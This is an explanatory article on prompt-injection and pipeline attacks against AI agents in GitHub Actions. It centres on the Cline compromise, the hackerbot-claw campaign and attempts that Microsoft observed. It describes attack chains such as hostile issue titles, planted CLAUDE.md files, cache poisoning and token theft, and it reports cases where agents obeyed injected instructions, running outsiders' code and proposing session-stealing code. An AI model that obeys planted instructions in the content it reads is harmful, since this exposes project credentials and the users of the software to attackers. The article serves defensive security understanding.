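# Security incidents involving AI agents in software supply chains

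## AI agents in software pipelines and how outside text can steer them

Software projects increasingly give routine work to AI agents, programs in which a language model reads material, chooses an action and carries it out with tools such as a file editor or a command line. Many run inside a project's continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) pipeline, the automated system that builds, tests and releases the software whenever the project changes. They label bug reports, review proposed code and help prepare releases. This work requires them to read text that strangers can write, often while they hold credentials that let them alter the project or its published packages. An attacker may be able to word that text so that the agent uses its access to harm the project.

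Most of the known cases involve GitHub, a site where developers store code and work on it together, and GitHub Actions, its service for running pipelines.

### From a new issue to an automated reply

Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue, which is a bug report or request, on a public project. The project may contain a workflow that runs in response. A workflow is a file that tells GitHub Actions what to run, on which event and with which permissions. GitHub gives labelling new issues as a standard example.

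GitHub then starts a runner, the temporary machine that runs the workflow. Before each job in the workflow begins, GitHub issues a repository token, a credential that lets the job act on that one repository and expires when the job finishes. The permissions in the workflow determine whether the token can only read the project or also change it. Microsoft says a workflow can also pass the runner other secrets, including cloud credentials, package publishing tokens and keys for outside services. Any secret available to a workflow is a pipeline credential, and a workflow that runs an agent usually needs at least the key for the AI provider's service in addition to the token.

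Next the workflow assembles a prompt. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simplified version of the issue labeller from the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The workflow inserts the issue's title and text right beside the maintainers' instructions to suggest suitable labels. The harness, the software that supplies a model's context, tools and permissions, passes all of this to the model. A second job then applies the labels from the model's answer. A triage agent, one that reads new issues or pull requests and labels, answers or routes them, may also post a comment in reply to the user. All of this can happen before anyone on the project has looked at the issue.

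An agent's permissions vary between setups. Anthropic's Claude Code Action runs the company's coding agent in a workflow, and users who follow the setup instructions give it permission to read and write the repository's files, issues and pull requests. In the pattern from GitHub's *IssueOps* guide, the main AI job has no write permission, and a separate mechanism posts comments.

By default, Anthropic also lets only people with write access to the repository start its agent. Anthropic's *Security* page describes opening the agent to others as a significant risk, acceptable only for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as labelling. But a triage agent with this restriction is not much use to a public project, because outsiders file most of the reports it would sort.

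Such setups are common. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub code search in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that refer to Google's Gemini CLI Action. A project can have several such files, and the search would miss workflows that call an agent's command-line program directly, a practice that Wang and colleagues also found. The counts also include workflows that only trusted contributors can start, so they give little indication of how many agents a stranger could reach.

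### Why one altered release reaches so many people

A program written in Python typically relies on packages from PyPI, the language's public registry, and those packages rely on others. This network of packages, tools and services is called the software supply chain. Projects release into it with a publish token, a credential that lets its holder release a new version of a package or extension. An attacker who obtains the token, or gains control of the pipeline that uses it, can put altered code into an official release and reach everyone who updates, without needing to know who those users are.

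A series of thefts in early 2026 shows how one stolen credential can lead to others. According to the commentator Trent (2026), in *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks*, attackers stole a token in February from a workflow of Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. On March 19 they replaced the code behind most version tags of two Trivy components that other projects' pipelines call by name. The next time those pipelines ran, they executed the attackers' code, which collected their credentials. In *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, Fiedler and Larson (2026), who work on security for the Python Software Foundation, connect the Trivy breach to an exposed token and then to malicious releases of two PyPI packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx. The attackers first got in through a workflow that ran an outsider's code, so they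 did not need to manipulate an AI agent. An agent with the same credentials would give attackers another way in, and they could then follow the same steps.

Users can partly protect themselves by pinning dependencies, which means naming the exact version of each one so that a project does not pick up a newer malicious version. Schütze (2026), in *Securing Python projects from supply-chain attacks*, points out that pinning leaves gaps because PyPI lets publishers add files to an existing release for up to 14 days, and GitHub lets the owner of a tag point it at different code, as happened with Trivy. Schütze recommends recording a cryptographic hash of each file so that the installer rejects anything that has changed.

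### Prompt injection and script injection

Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older database attack that also exploits mixing trusted and untrusted content. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that many people now confuse it with jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into producing something its maker would find embarrassing. In prompt injection, the text comes from a third party and the people who deployed the agent are at risk, but developers who think it means jailbreaking tend to dismiss it as the AI vendor's problem.

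The attack is possible because a model receives the maintainer's instructions and the stranger's bug report as one sequence of tokens, the small units in which it processes language, and cannot reliably tell which parts to follow as instructions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, advises designers to assume that a model is "inherently confusable" and to manage the remaining risk, because no product removes it. Models lack the dependable separation between commands and data that databases have, and ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's view that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

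Software pipelines were vulnerable to injection before they used AI agents. GitHub's *Script injections* describes workflows that copy a field an outsider controls, such as the title of a pull request, into a script that the runner then executes. The outsider's text does harm if it forms valid code where it is inserted. Fiedler and Larson recount an attack of this kind on elementary-data, a PyPI package, in April 2026. One of the project's workflows put the text of comments straight into a script that ran with a token that could write to the repository. Someone posted a crafted comment and used the token to add a malicious file and mark a new release, which the project's own pipeline then published.

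Maintainers can fix this kind of workflow by keeping outside text away from anything that would execute it. GitHub describes the flaw as very common and relatively easy to address. An equivalent fix is hardly possible for an agent, because its job is to read the outside text. Wang and colleagues describe attacks on agents as relying on semantic influence rather than valid syntax. Plain English can be enough if the model treats it as an instruction, so a check for stray code may miss it.

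Both kinds of injection can also occur in the same workflow. In the Codex labelling example, a script in a second job receives the agent's answer. Wang and colleagues count this as a separate route of attack, because an outsider who influences the answer also influences the later steps that use it. Even an agent with no tools can pass on an attacker's influence this way.

Isbarov and colleagues note that leading models increasingly resist instructions planted in the body of an issue or pull request. They worry more about agent instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, which an agent loads from the repository as guidance from the project's owner. Some workflows fetch an outsider's proposed changes before the agent starts. If those changes include an instruction file, the harness gives it to the model with the owner's authority, although no one on the project has accepted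 it.

### The lethal trifecta

What a misled agent can do depends on what it can access. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test of whether an agent is in danger. It applies to an agent that can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. An attacker can then use the untrusted content to make the agent fetch the data and send it out.

A triage agent on a public project meets two of these conditions because it reads issues, which are untrusted content, and replies in comments that anyone can read. Its owners have the most control over the condition of access to private data. The project's code is already public, so the risk to private data depends on which pipeline credentials are on the runner and whether the agent can also read private repositories.

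Willison advises avoiding the combination entirely. Vendors sell filters that they say catch 95 percent of attacks, but Willison considers that a failing grade in web application security. Vendors promptly fixed most of the earlier cases Willison lists, usually by closing the channel through which the data left, but nobody does that for a developer who assembles an agent from separate tools.

The trifecta is arguably too narrow for pipelines because it describes data theft. An agent that can change files or publish a release can harm a project's users without leaking any secrets. The Agents Rule of Two, which Microsoft recommends for AI workflows, also covers this case. Under this rule, no workflow should combine untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change something or communicate externally.

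### What an outsider's submission can set off

GitHub already had rules for strangers who submit hostile code. An outsider normally proposes a code change, called a pull request, from a fork, which is a separate copy of the repository. The usual trigger for testing a pull request takes both the code and the workflow file from the proposed change, so a stranger may control everything that runs. GitHub therefore gives runs from forks a read-only token and withholds the project's other secrets, as its *Securely using pull_request_target* explains.

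These limits are inconvenient for anyone who wants an AI agent to review strangers' pull requests, since a workflow without secrets has no key for the AI provider. In their tests, Isbarov and colleagues had to change the Gemini workflow's trigger to pull_request_target before it could use secrets on pull requests from forks. Maintainers who want AI reviews of these pull requests have the same reason to change the trigger.

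The pull_request_target trigger takes the workflow file from the project's main branch. Because the owner controls that file, GitHub gives the run secrets and a token with write access. GitHub intended the trigger for chores such as labelling, which don't involve the contributor's code. If a maintainer adds a step that fetches and runs that code, it runs with the project's credentials. This mistake is known as a "pwn request". Fiedler and Larson stress that the maintainers who made it were not careless, because the unsafe version of a workflow differs from the safe one by one line.

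The reference note *Triggers and Privilege* (2026) compares the main cases as follows. Workflow authors can reduce the token's permissions below the level shown.

| What starts the workflow | Who can cause it | Repository token | Other secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code pushed to the project | Collaborators | Read and write | Available |
| Pull request from a fork, usual trigger | Anyone | Read only | Withheld |
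| Pull request from a fork, pull_request_target | Anyone | Read and write | Available |
| New issue or comment | Anyone | Read and write | Available |

The last row is the important one for triage agents. An issue contains no program for the runner to execute, so a conventional script that adds a fixed label to every new issue can safely run with full privileges. Those privileges are no longer safe once an agent reads the issue, because the agent can act on instructions written in it. The same applies to pull_request_target, where a workflow that never runs the contributor's code may still give an agent the contributor's description to read.

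GitHub has started to restrict the riskiest trigger. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard component for fetching code that blocks the common forms of pwn request. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) then set a date for blocking the trigger in all public repositories whose owners have not explicitly allowed it. That date is a month later than GitHub first planned. The block applies only to this trigger, so a triage agent that starts when someone opens an issue would be just as exposed afterwards.

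### Three grades of case

Reported attacks on these agents range from credential theft to laboratory exercises, and headlines often blur the difference, so it helps to sort them into three grades. In a confirmed compromise, an attacker does real damage. For example, an anonymous attacker published an unauthorised release of the AI coding tool Cline. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the project had been slow to act on an earlier warning about its triage agent.

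An observed attempt is a real attack that failed or has not been shown to succeed. For example, Microsoft saw people plant instructions for agents in public repositories that use AI workflows from several vendors. This is good evidence that people intended to attack the agents, but weak evidence that the attacks caused any loss.

A demonstration is a researcher's proof that an attack works. The GitInject experiments have this grade, as does Microsoft's laboratory test of Claude Code Action, in which planted text led the agent to reveal an API key. The grades measure evidence of harm and have little to do with how serious a flaw is. A demonstration may expose a flaw that could have reached thousands of projects, yet not show whether any attacker ever found it.

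## The Cline compromise of February 2026

On 21 December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source AI coding assistant, added a triage agent to their GitHub repository. Cline's makers had recently celebrated five million installs. Many users run Cline as an extension in a code editor such as VS Code, but it also has a command-line version, the Cline CLI, on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Eight weeks after the maintainers added the agent, someone used a stolen publish token to release an unauthorised version of the CLI.

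Nobody disputes the release itself. The triage agent was probably how the attacker got in, but the public evidence for that is circumstantial.

### An agent that any GitHub user could start

The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Code Action. The action can normally be triggered only by people with write access, but Cline had removed that restriction, so anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue. Khan (2026), the security researcher who found the flaw, writes in *Clinejection* that the agent was meant to spare the maintainers the work of a first response. (Willison's post of the same name is a commentary on Khan's.) Although this job was modest, the agent had tools to run shell commands on the runner, edit files and fetch web pages.

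The workflow copied each issue's title into the agent's prompt. Khan tested a hostile title on a copy of the repository, changed only to log more detail. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, treated the title as an instruction and ran an outsider's code in every attempt, though Khan does not give the number of attempts. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) concedes that such a set-up is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

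The workflow's formal permissions looked much safer. Its repository token could read the code and write to issues but could not change the code. The only other secret the workflow could access directly was the key for Anthropic's service. A reviewer who read only this file might reasonably have concluded that an attacker could at worst steal that key and vandalise some issues.

### How the build cache led to the release credentials

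Projects often save time by keeping files from one pipeline run in a build cache for the next, typically the outside packages that the software needs. In build-cache poisoning, an attacker puts altered files into the cache so that a later run uses them as if they were genuine.

On GitHub, all workflows that run on a project's default branch, its main line of code, can read and write the same cache, even if their authors never set up caching. Cline's triage workflow therefore shared a cache with the workflow that published its nightly releases, which are test versions built automatically from the latest code. Khan had warned in earlier research that GitHub's caching involved insecure design decisions, while noting that the behaviour was "considered working as intended".

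A GitHub workflow cannot overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage workflow had no permission to delete one. But GitHub discards the least recently used entries once a repository exceeds its storage allowance, and an attacker can then put altered files in their place. Until November 2025, GitHub cleared the excess only once a day. It then began clearing it immediately, which Khan says made poisoning much easier for an attacker without permission to delete entries.

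Cline's nightly release workflow used the cache, though its production release workflow did not. The nightly workflow held publish tokens for npm and for two sites that distribute editor extensions, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. Altered files in the cache would run in that workflow at the next scheduled release and could steal the tokens. The attacker would not need a maintainer to approve anything or even view the issue.

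The tokens for Cline's nightly releases could also be used to publish production releases, so anyone who stole one could release code to ordinary users. The two extension sites tie a token to a publisher rather than to one extension, and the same publisher account owned Cline's nightly and production extensions. On npm a token can be limited to one package, but Cline released its nightly and production CLI under the same package name.

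Cline told Khan in February that production releases needed a maintainer's approval, which had reduced the exposure. That requirement protected the production workflow but would not have stopped someone with a stolen token from uploading a release directly to the registry.

### Five weeks of unanswered reports

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private vulnerability reporting channel and emailed Cline's security address the same day. Another researcher then tried to help by contacting the Cline team on Discord. Khan wrote to one of Cline's developers on 8 January and sent a direct message to the chief executive on X on 18 January. Cline did not reply to any of these messages. A last email on 7 February produced only a ticket number.

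Khan published the findings on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows and began replacing its credentials within 30 minutes, so the delay had little to do with the difficulty of the fix. The danger was publicly known by then, since the security company Aikido had already described the same misconfiguration under the name PromptPwnd. On 11 February Cline told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable" and that a report from 1 January should not have needed public disclosure to get attention. Most of the vendors in Willison's list of earlier cases had been much quicker.

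### The token that survived

Rotating a credential means issuing a new one and cancelling the old one, so that a stolen copy stops working. Cline says it did this for the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX on 9 February. For npm, somebody deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. The team checked npm's token page for the organisation and saw no active tokens, but that page did not show the exposed one.

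Cline had another chance to catch the mistake. On 10 February Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX. Khan forwarded the claim to Cline, which replied the next day that it had rotated every publication credential and that all earlier tokens were invalid. It had also compared its releases with its source code, including all 41 versions on npm, and found nothing unauthorised.

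That audit was probably accurate, but it could not rule out a stolen token, because an attacker who has not yet used one leaves no unauthorised release to find. Testing the old npm token would have shown whether it still worked. On 17 February, after the attacker had used the token, Cline admitted to Khan, "You were right, and we should have investigated that more carefully". The post-mortem explains the mix-up over the tokens in detail but leaves out the anonymous warning.

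### What version 2.3.0 did

The unauthorised release, cline@2.3.0, went live on npm at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 and marked the bad one as deprecated seven minutes later, so the exposure lasted about eight hours.

The attacker had changed only the file that describes the package to npm, which now had a new version number and an instruction to install a second program, OpenClaw, on the user's machine. OpenClaw is a popular open-source AI agent that runs on its owner's computer and can execute commands and work with files there. The Cline program itself was byte-for-byte identical to the previous release. Cline traced every version of its editor extensions from the period to an authorised run of its pipeline. It found no unauthorised changes to its source code and reports that the attacker took no user data.

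*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. This is close to normal traffic, since *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to the attack, or about 4,650 every eight hours. The attacker seems simply to have reached the people and machines that would have fetched Cline anyway.

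The number of downloads can exceed the number of affected users, because a single developer or automated build can fetch a package many times. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* nonetheless presents the download figure as roughly 4,000 developer systems. Microsoft's threat intelligence team noticed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day (The Hacker News, 2026), which is better evidence that the release had an effect.

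Security companies disagreed about how dangerous the attack was. Likhith, writing for the security firm StepSecurity, called OpenClaw an exceptionally valuable implant because it has wide access to the machine and can keep running in the background after a restart. Plate, a researcher at Endor Labs, found that the release neither installed nor started this background service, and thought the attack was more like a prank. Likhith also pointed to a critical flaw in older versions of OpenClaw, but the attacker's release fetched the latest version, which should already have had the fix. Plate's reading fits the release better, as Likhith's concern applies more to an agent that is running and open to outside instructions.

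The public databases also classify the release inconsistently. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), a copy of the official advisory GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7, rates the severity as low. A second entry for the same release, OSV's *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026), lists it as malware, although Cline insists that it delivered no malicious code. The low rating fits the harm that users suffered but understates the attacker's access, since the attacker could have used the same token to publish a program that stole passwords.

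A compromise of Cline's extensions could have done even more harm. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) stresses that many users let the extensions update automatically, so malicious code in one would have run inside developers' editors with access to their credentials and source code. Snyk, which has a security partnership with Cline, distinguishes this scenario from what happened.

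StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release within 14 minutes, partly because an ordinary account had uploaded it without the signed record that linked earlier versions to Cline's pipeline. Users who checked for that record could have noticed it was missing, although Plate doubts that anyone can do this by hand for the hundreds of packages that a project may pull in indirectly.

### How the attacker probably got in

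Khan had been checking Cline's public pipeline records since reporting the flaw. Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly release runs failed, with a routine clean-up step ending without any output. This rarely happens in a normal run, but it is a known sign of a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had published in December 2024. In at least one run, the restored cache also seemed to lack the packages it should have held, yet something in it had altered the clean-up step.

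This is good evidence that someone tampered with the cache, but it does not show which workflow they used to reach it. When publishing on 9 February, Khan called the triage agent "the most obvious path" but said it was unclear whether the intruder had used it, or whether the intruder was another researcher.

The strongest evidence about the entry point came ten days later. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used an AI agent to search an archive of public GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from Cline's repository. An unknown account had opened the issue on 28 January, 12 minutes after copying the project, and the issue's title contained instructions for the triage agent. The account closed the issue about five minutes later and changed the title to "user error". It opened and closed more test issues until 31 January, when the suspicious failures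 began.

The planted text closely resembled Khan's. Khan had tested the attack on 2 January in a separate public repository, and confirmed to Bargury that the repository had stayed public until recently. Bargury concludes that the intruder was probably watching Khan's GitHub activity and copied the method while Cline was still ignoring the report. In an update quoted in *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, Khan said that a different actor had found the test and used it to attack Cline and obtain the publication credentials. Khan added that none of the overt testing had taken place on Cline's repository.

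These dates bear on whether Khan's decision to publish caused the compromise. The hostile issue appeared 12 days before Khan's article, and Cline shut down the triage workflow within half an hour of the article's publication. If the attacker came in through the agent, the theft almost certainly happened before the article appeared. According to Snyk's summary, an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after disclosure, but that is when the attacker used the token, so the summary can easily mislead readers about when the theft happened. Khan's public test repository is harder to excuse, since the attacker seems to have learned the method from it. But Cline would have fixed the flaw before 28 January if it had acted on the original report.

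The reconstruction still has gaps. The planted issue title contained an instruction to run code that Bargury could not recover, so nobody outside Cline can confirm that the agent ran it or what it did. No public record shows the npm token leaving the nightly workflow. Nothing directly ties the account that opened the issue to the person who published version 2.3.0 three weeks later, because that person used Cline's own npm account.

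Bargury is confident that it was the same person, probably a bug bounty hunter. The account had recently tried a different attack on a test repository where the software company New Relic invited such research, and the payload in the Cline attack was harmless. The anonymous email to Khan would also fit this explanation if the same person sent it. However, a harmless payload is weak evidence of good intentions, and distributing an unauthorised program to thousands of machines goes well beyond a demonstration.

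Cline's post-mortem strongly suggests the route but does not confirm it. Its account of how the incident happened describes the triage agent, the shared cache and the nightly workflow only in terms of what an attacker "could" do. Elsewhere, though, Cline calls the npm credential "the exposed token" and says that the credentials for its JetBrains extension were "never exposed through this vulnerability", which implies that the other credentials were. It also thanks Khan for identifying signs of compromise in the nightly workflows.

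Cline never states who took the token, when they took it, or which run leaked it. It told Khan on 10 February that it was reviewing past workflow activity, and the records of the triage runs from 28 January would have been the obvious place to look. The post-mortem includes the results of audits of releases and code changes but no findings about those runs.

Other accounts differ in how confidently they say the attacker got in through the agent. The Hacker News describes the route through the agent and the cache, then reports that "this is exactly what happened". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says more cautiously that an unknown actor "reportedly exploited" the agent. The cautious wording is better supported, although no published evidence points to another way in.

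### What Cline changed

Cline removed its AI triage workflows. It says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access. It also stopped using the build cache in every workflow that handles publication credentials. The cache change matters even without an AI agent, because an intruder who controlled another minor workflow could have reached the nightly release the same way.

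Cline now publishes to npm only through trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts releases from a named pipeline that proves its identity with a short-lived credential. This leaves no permanent publish token to steal or forget. Likhith and Plate both found that Cline was already using trusted publishing before the attack, so the change was to disable the older, token-based method. As far as Plate could tell, the project had never done this, although npm's documentation strongly recommends restricting token-based publishing.

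Trusted publishing would not have been enough on its own. An attacker whose code runs inside the release workflow may be able to publish under the pipeline's own identity, and the signed record would then make the release look legitimate. Cline protects against this by keeping the shared cache out of its release workflows.

Cline also now requires staff who rotate a credential to test that the old one has stopped working, or match its fingerprint, instead of relying on a management page. When it published the post-mortem, Cline was still setting up a formal process for vulnerability reports, with response deadlines and a monitored inbox, and arranging outside audits of its pipeline. Khan had also recommended giving nightly releases their own package names and a separate publisher account, so that a test credential could never publish a production version. Cline's list does not include that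 measure, although the company says it is reviewing all the credentials its automation uses.

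## Attack attempts seen in public repositories

Ten days after the unauthorised Cline release, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking the pipelines of well-known open-source projects. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Its successful attacks exploited ordinary workflow flaws, although some coverage presented the episode as AI attacking AI. It also tried to manipulate the AI agents that two of the projects used, but the agents refused.

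The bot's account spent its first week setting up a profile page and a server. It attacked its first target on 27 February and its last known one on 2 March. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) wrongly dates the start of the attacks to 21 February.

### What hackerbot-claw attacked

*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), by StepSecurity's co-founder, gives the fullest list of targets, based mainly on public build logs. One target was the monitoring company Datadog, whose staff could check their own audit logs. Their account, *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper), settles one case that Sharma could only call likely and adds another target.

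| Project | What the workflow trusted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | Code in a pull request | The attacker's code ran and sent out a repository token with write access |
| Akri | A script in a pull request | The attacker's code ran |
| Trivy | A build component in a pull request | The attacker's code ran with a powerful token available |
| datadog-iac-scanner | File names | The attacker's code ran and pushed a harmless commit to a side branch |
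| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | A branch name | The attacker's code probably ran |
| RustPython | A branch name | The runner began executing the injected text, but the main payload failed |
| ambient-code | An agent instruction file | The AI reviewer refused |
| datadog-agent | The text of two issues | The triage agent refused |

Every successful attack here used a pwn request or script injection. At several projects, any GitHub user could start the vulnerable workflow by posting a comment. Trivy's workflow executed code from pull requests because it loaded one of its build components from the outsider's copy of the project. Its developers had written a note in the workflow that it never executed such code, according to *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026), a report for the company Pillar Security.

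Datadog's workflow also had permission to write to the repository, but the company's general rules limited the damage by blocking direct pushes to main branches and preventing workflows from approving pull requests. Datadog found no critical secrets at risk. The consequences at awesome-go are less clear because Cohen could not establish whether the attacker used the stolen token before it expired.

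### Why the totals differ

Sharma's article gives three success counts for the same seven targets: at least four, five, and at least six. Four is the safest figure because, with Datadog's confirmation, the attacker's code certainly ran in four projects. Adding Microsoft's probable case makes five, and adding RustPython makes six if a payload that started and then failed counts as a success.

Cohen counts six targets, leaving out RustPython, and Cohen's full report confirms code execution in three. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* lists eight targets because it includes datadog-agent. Hamsen and colleagues retrieved the account's activity log after GitHub removed the account, and counted 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories. Cohen counts 14 pull requests, two fewer, which matches the two that Sharma found at RustPython.

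Some news reports overstated the attacks' success. SC Media's *AI bot facilitates sweeping GitHub repository compromise* relays a list of compromised projects that includes ambient-code, where the attack failed.

### A human operator with an AI tool

Sharma largely accepts the account's claim of autonomy. Cohen examined the claim more closely and found strong signs of automation, such as a gap of only 11 seconds between copying a project and submitting the first change. But someone had started 10 of the 69 runs of the account's profile workflow by hand, within two regular daily windows. Shortly after the Trivy attack, the account began updating its public profile less often, as if to attract less attention.

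Cohen concludes that a human chose the targets and strategy and used a language model to carry out the attacks, and that the "autonomous agent" persona was partly a cover story. This explanation seems better, but the evidence is indirect, and a scheduled program could produce some of the same patterns.

### Four attempts to steer the defenders' agents

The best-known attempt took place on 28 February at ambient-code, which used Claude Code to review pull requests. The attacker submitted a pull request that replaced the project's CLAUDE.md file with instructions to alter the project and post a false approval. The review workflow used pull_request_target, fetched the attacker's version of the file and told the agent to read it as the project's master instructions. The workflow's token had write access to the repository, and the repository's owners had allowed any GitHub user to start the workflow.

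The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised the attack and posted a public warning. Twelve minutes after the first attempt, the attacker tried again with instructions that looked more like normal project policy. The agent refused again, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

Ambient-code had two defences by Sharma's own account, although Sharma calls the model's detection the only defence that held in the campaign. The other was the harness, which let the agent read pull requests and post comments but not edit files or commit changes. If the model had obeyed, it could still have posted the false approval, which might have misled a maintainer, but it could not have altered the project directly.

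The day before the ambient-code attempt, hackerbot-claw opened two issues aimed at the triage agent in Datadog's datadog-agent repository, though many accounts treat ambient-code as the only attempt of this kind. The first issue tried to make the agent relabel every open issue. The second tried to change the file that lists who must review changes to the code. Both referred to specific safeguards in the agent's instructions, which the attacker had evidently studied. The agent identified both as attacks. Cohen had taken the issues for decoys, but Hamsen and colleagues could read the agent's responses.

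Hamsen and colleagues also checked what would have happened if the agent had complied. An attacker who ran code in that workflow would have found no sensitive secrets and no way to add code to the repository.

Four refusals in four attempts are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about an attacker who tries many more times. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker given 100 attempts has a 21.7 percent chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7 percent chance against the older Sonnet 4.5. Khan's earlier test attacks on Cline's triage agent all succeeded.

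### Who damaged Trivy

Trivy suffered the worst damage. An attacker deleted its releases from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1, renamed the repository, made it private and put an empty one in its place. The attacker also published a malicious version of Trivy's editor extension. Pipelines that downloaded Trivy from GitHub stopped working. Aqua Security restored the repository the same day, and the maintainers found no changes to the source code.

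Sharma and Cohen both blame hackerbot-claw for all of this. The maintainers' audit logs, which Robert, in *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, sets out in order, make that hard to accept. All times are UTC:

- **27 February, 00:18.** An account that BoostSecurity identifies as MegaGame10418 opened a pull request against the vulnerable workflow. It added code to collect the runner's secrets, then closed the request about a minute after opening it.
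- **27 February, 12:01.** Someone began using a stolen personal access token, a credential that gave wide access to Aqua's projects.
- **28 February, 03:17.** Hackerbot-claw opened its own pull request.
- **1 March, 00:14.** A script began deleting the releases.

An attacker therefore had the token about 15 hours before hackerbot-claw's pull request. The maintainers at first believed one person controlled both accounts. But *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac, 2026), a tracker by a researcher at the security company Wiz, rates the claim that hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy as false. It quotes Aqua's later post-mortem, which found that the account's "user agent and behavioral patterns" differed from those of the other events.

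That verdict is probably right about the original theft and the worst of the damage, but hackerbot-claw also got into Trivy. Sharma found from the build log that its code had run there, and 19 minutes after it ran, a commit defaced the project's front page. The commit included a boast that hackerbot-claw had taken the token and revoked it.

The claim to have revoked the token may be true. In *20 Days Later*, Proulx (2026) found that scheduled jobs using the token failed from early on 28 February until the following evening, though Proulx attributes the failures to Aqua replacing the token. Either way, the token should have stopped working before the deletions on 1 March. But the maintainers' timeline attributes those deletions to the compromised token, so either the timeline is wrong on this point or the attacker had another credential.

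BoostSecurity also found that MegaGame10418 had tried a similar attack on a New Relic test repository on 27 January. The account that planted the hostile issue at Cline had recently attacked a New Relic test repository too. This is weak evidence that the same operator ran both accounts, because on 27 January alone, three accounts attacked the repository that BoostSecurity examined.

### The link to the March compromises

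Good evidence links the February theft to the malicious Trivy releases of 19 March. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes them as stages of the same attack. The company replaced its credentials after the first incident but missed some, and the attacker used those to keep access.

Exactly how the attacker got back in is less certain. According to the advisory text in NixOS's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised*, Aqua did not cancel all the old credentials at once. Over several days, an attacker could have used a credential that still worked to steal the replacements. Proulx, writing the day after the March attack, first reported that Aqua had never replaced the original token, then corrected this and left the question open.

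According to ramimac, the LiteLLM compromise that followed was part of the same campaign by TeamPCP, a criminal group. The security company Sophos also lists the Trivy compromise as the first of the group's supply-chain attacks that spring. The malware in the March releases carried the group's name. Aqua Security warns that this could be a false flag, but considers the attribution plausible because the malware resembles the group's earlier tools. Martin (2026) reports in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* that Australian police charged two men in August over alleged membership of the group.

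None of this evidence connects hackerbot-claw to the March attacks. StepSecurity's article on the attacks still opens with hackerbot-claw stealing the token, which is probably one reason many people continue to believe the two are connected.

### Microsoft's observed attempts

In June 2026 Microsoft described attempts to attack AI agents. In one, someone opened an issue with instructions inside an HTML comment, which GitHub does not display on the page. A maintainer reading the issue in a browser would not have seen the instructions, but the agent received the raw text, including the comment.

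The other example, on a fork of a major open-source documentation project, got further. An agent there handled new issues and could search files, read them and open pull requests. Someone submitted what looked like a feature request, which led the agent to add hidden code to a documentation page and propose the change. If a maintainer had merged the change and published the page, the code would have stolen visitors' login sessions.

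The agent could not merge the change, so a human reviewer could still have stopped the attack. It is also hard to say how serious the attempt was, because it took place in a fork of the original project. Microsoft believes the person was using the fork to test which instructions worked "before disclosing or exploiting them", so the person may have been a criminal or a researcher. The agent followed the planted instructions, but the original project may never have faced the same attack.

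### Attacks that leave no public trace

Hackerbot-claw was unusually easy to notice because it marked its branches with the same pair of emoji and published a running record of its results. MegaGame10418 did far more to avoid attention and probably enabled much worse damage. No other report on the campaign had mentioned the account when BoostSecurity named it. By then, GitHub had deleted the account and its pull request, so BoostSecurity recovered the malicious change from another copy of Trivy.

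Failed attacks on agents may also be easier to find than successful ones. At ambient-code, the agent publicly announced the attack, but an agent that had obeyed the attacker would have had no reason to do so. Datadog learned of the first attack on its repositories within seconds because it runs an AI system that checks outside contributions for malicious code. A small project without such checks might see only a strange pull request that its author had already closed.

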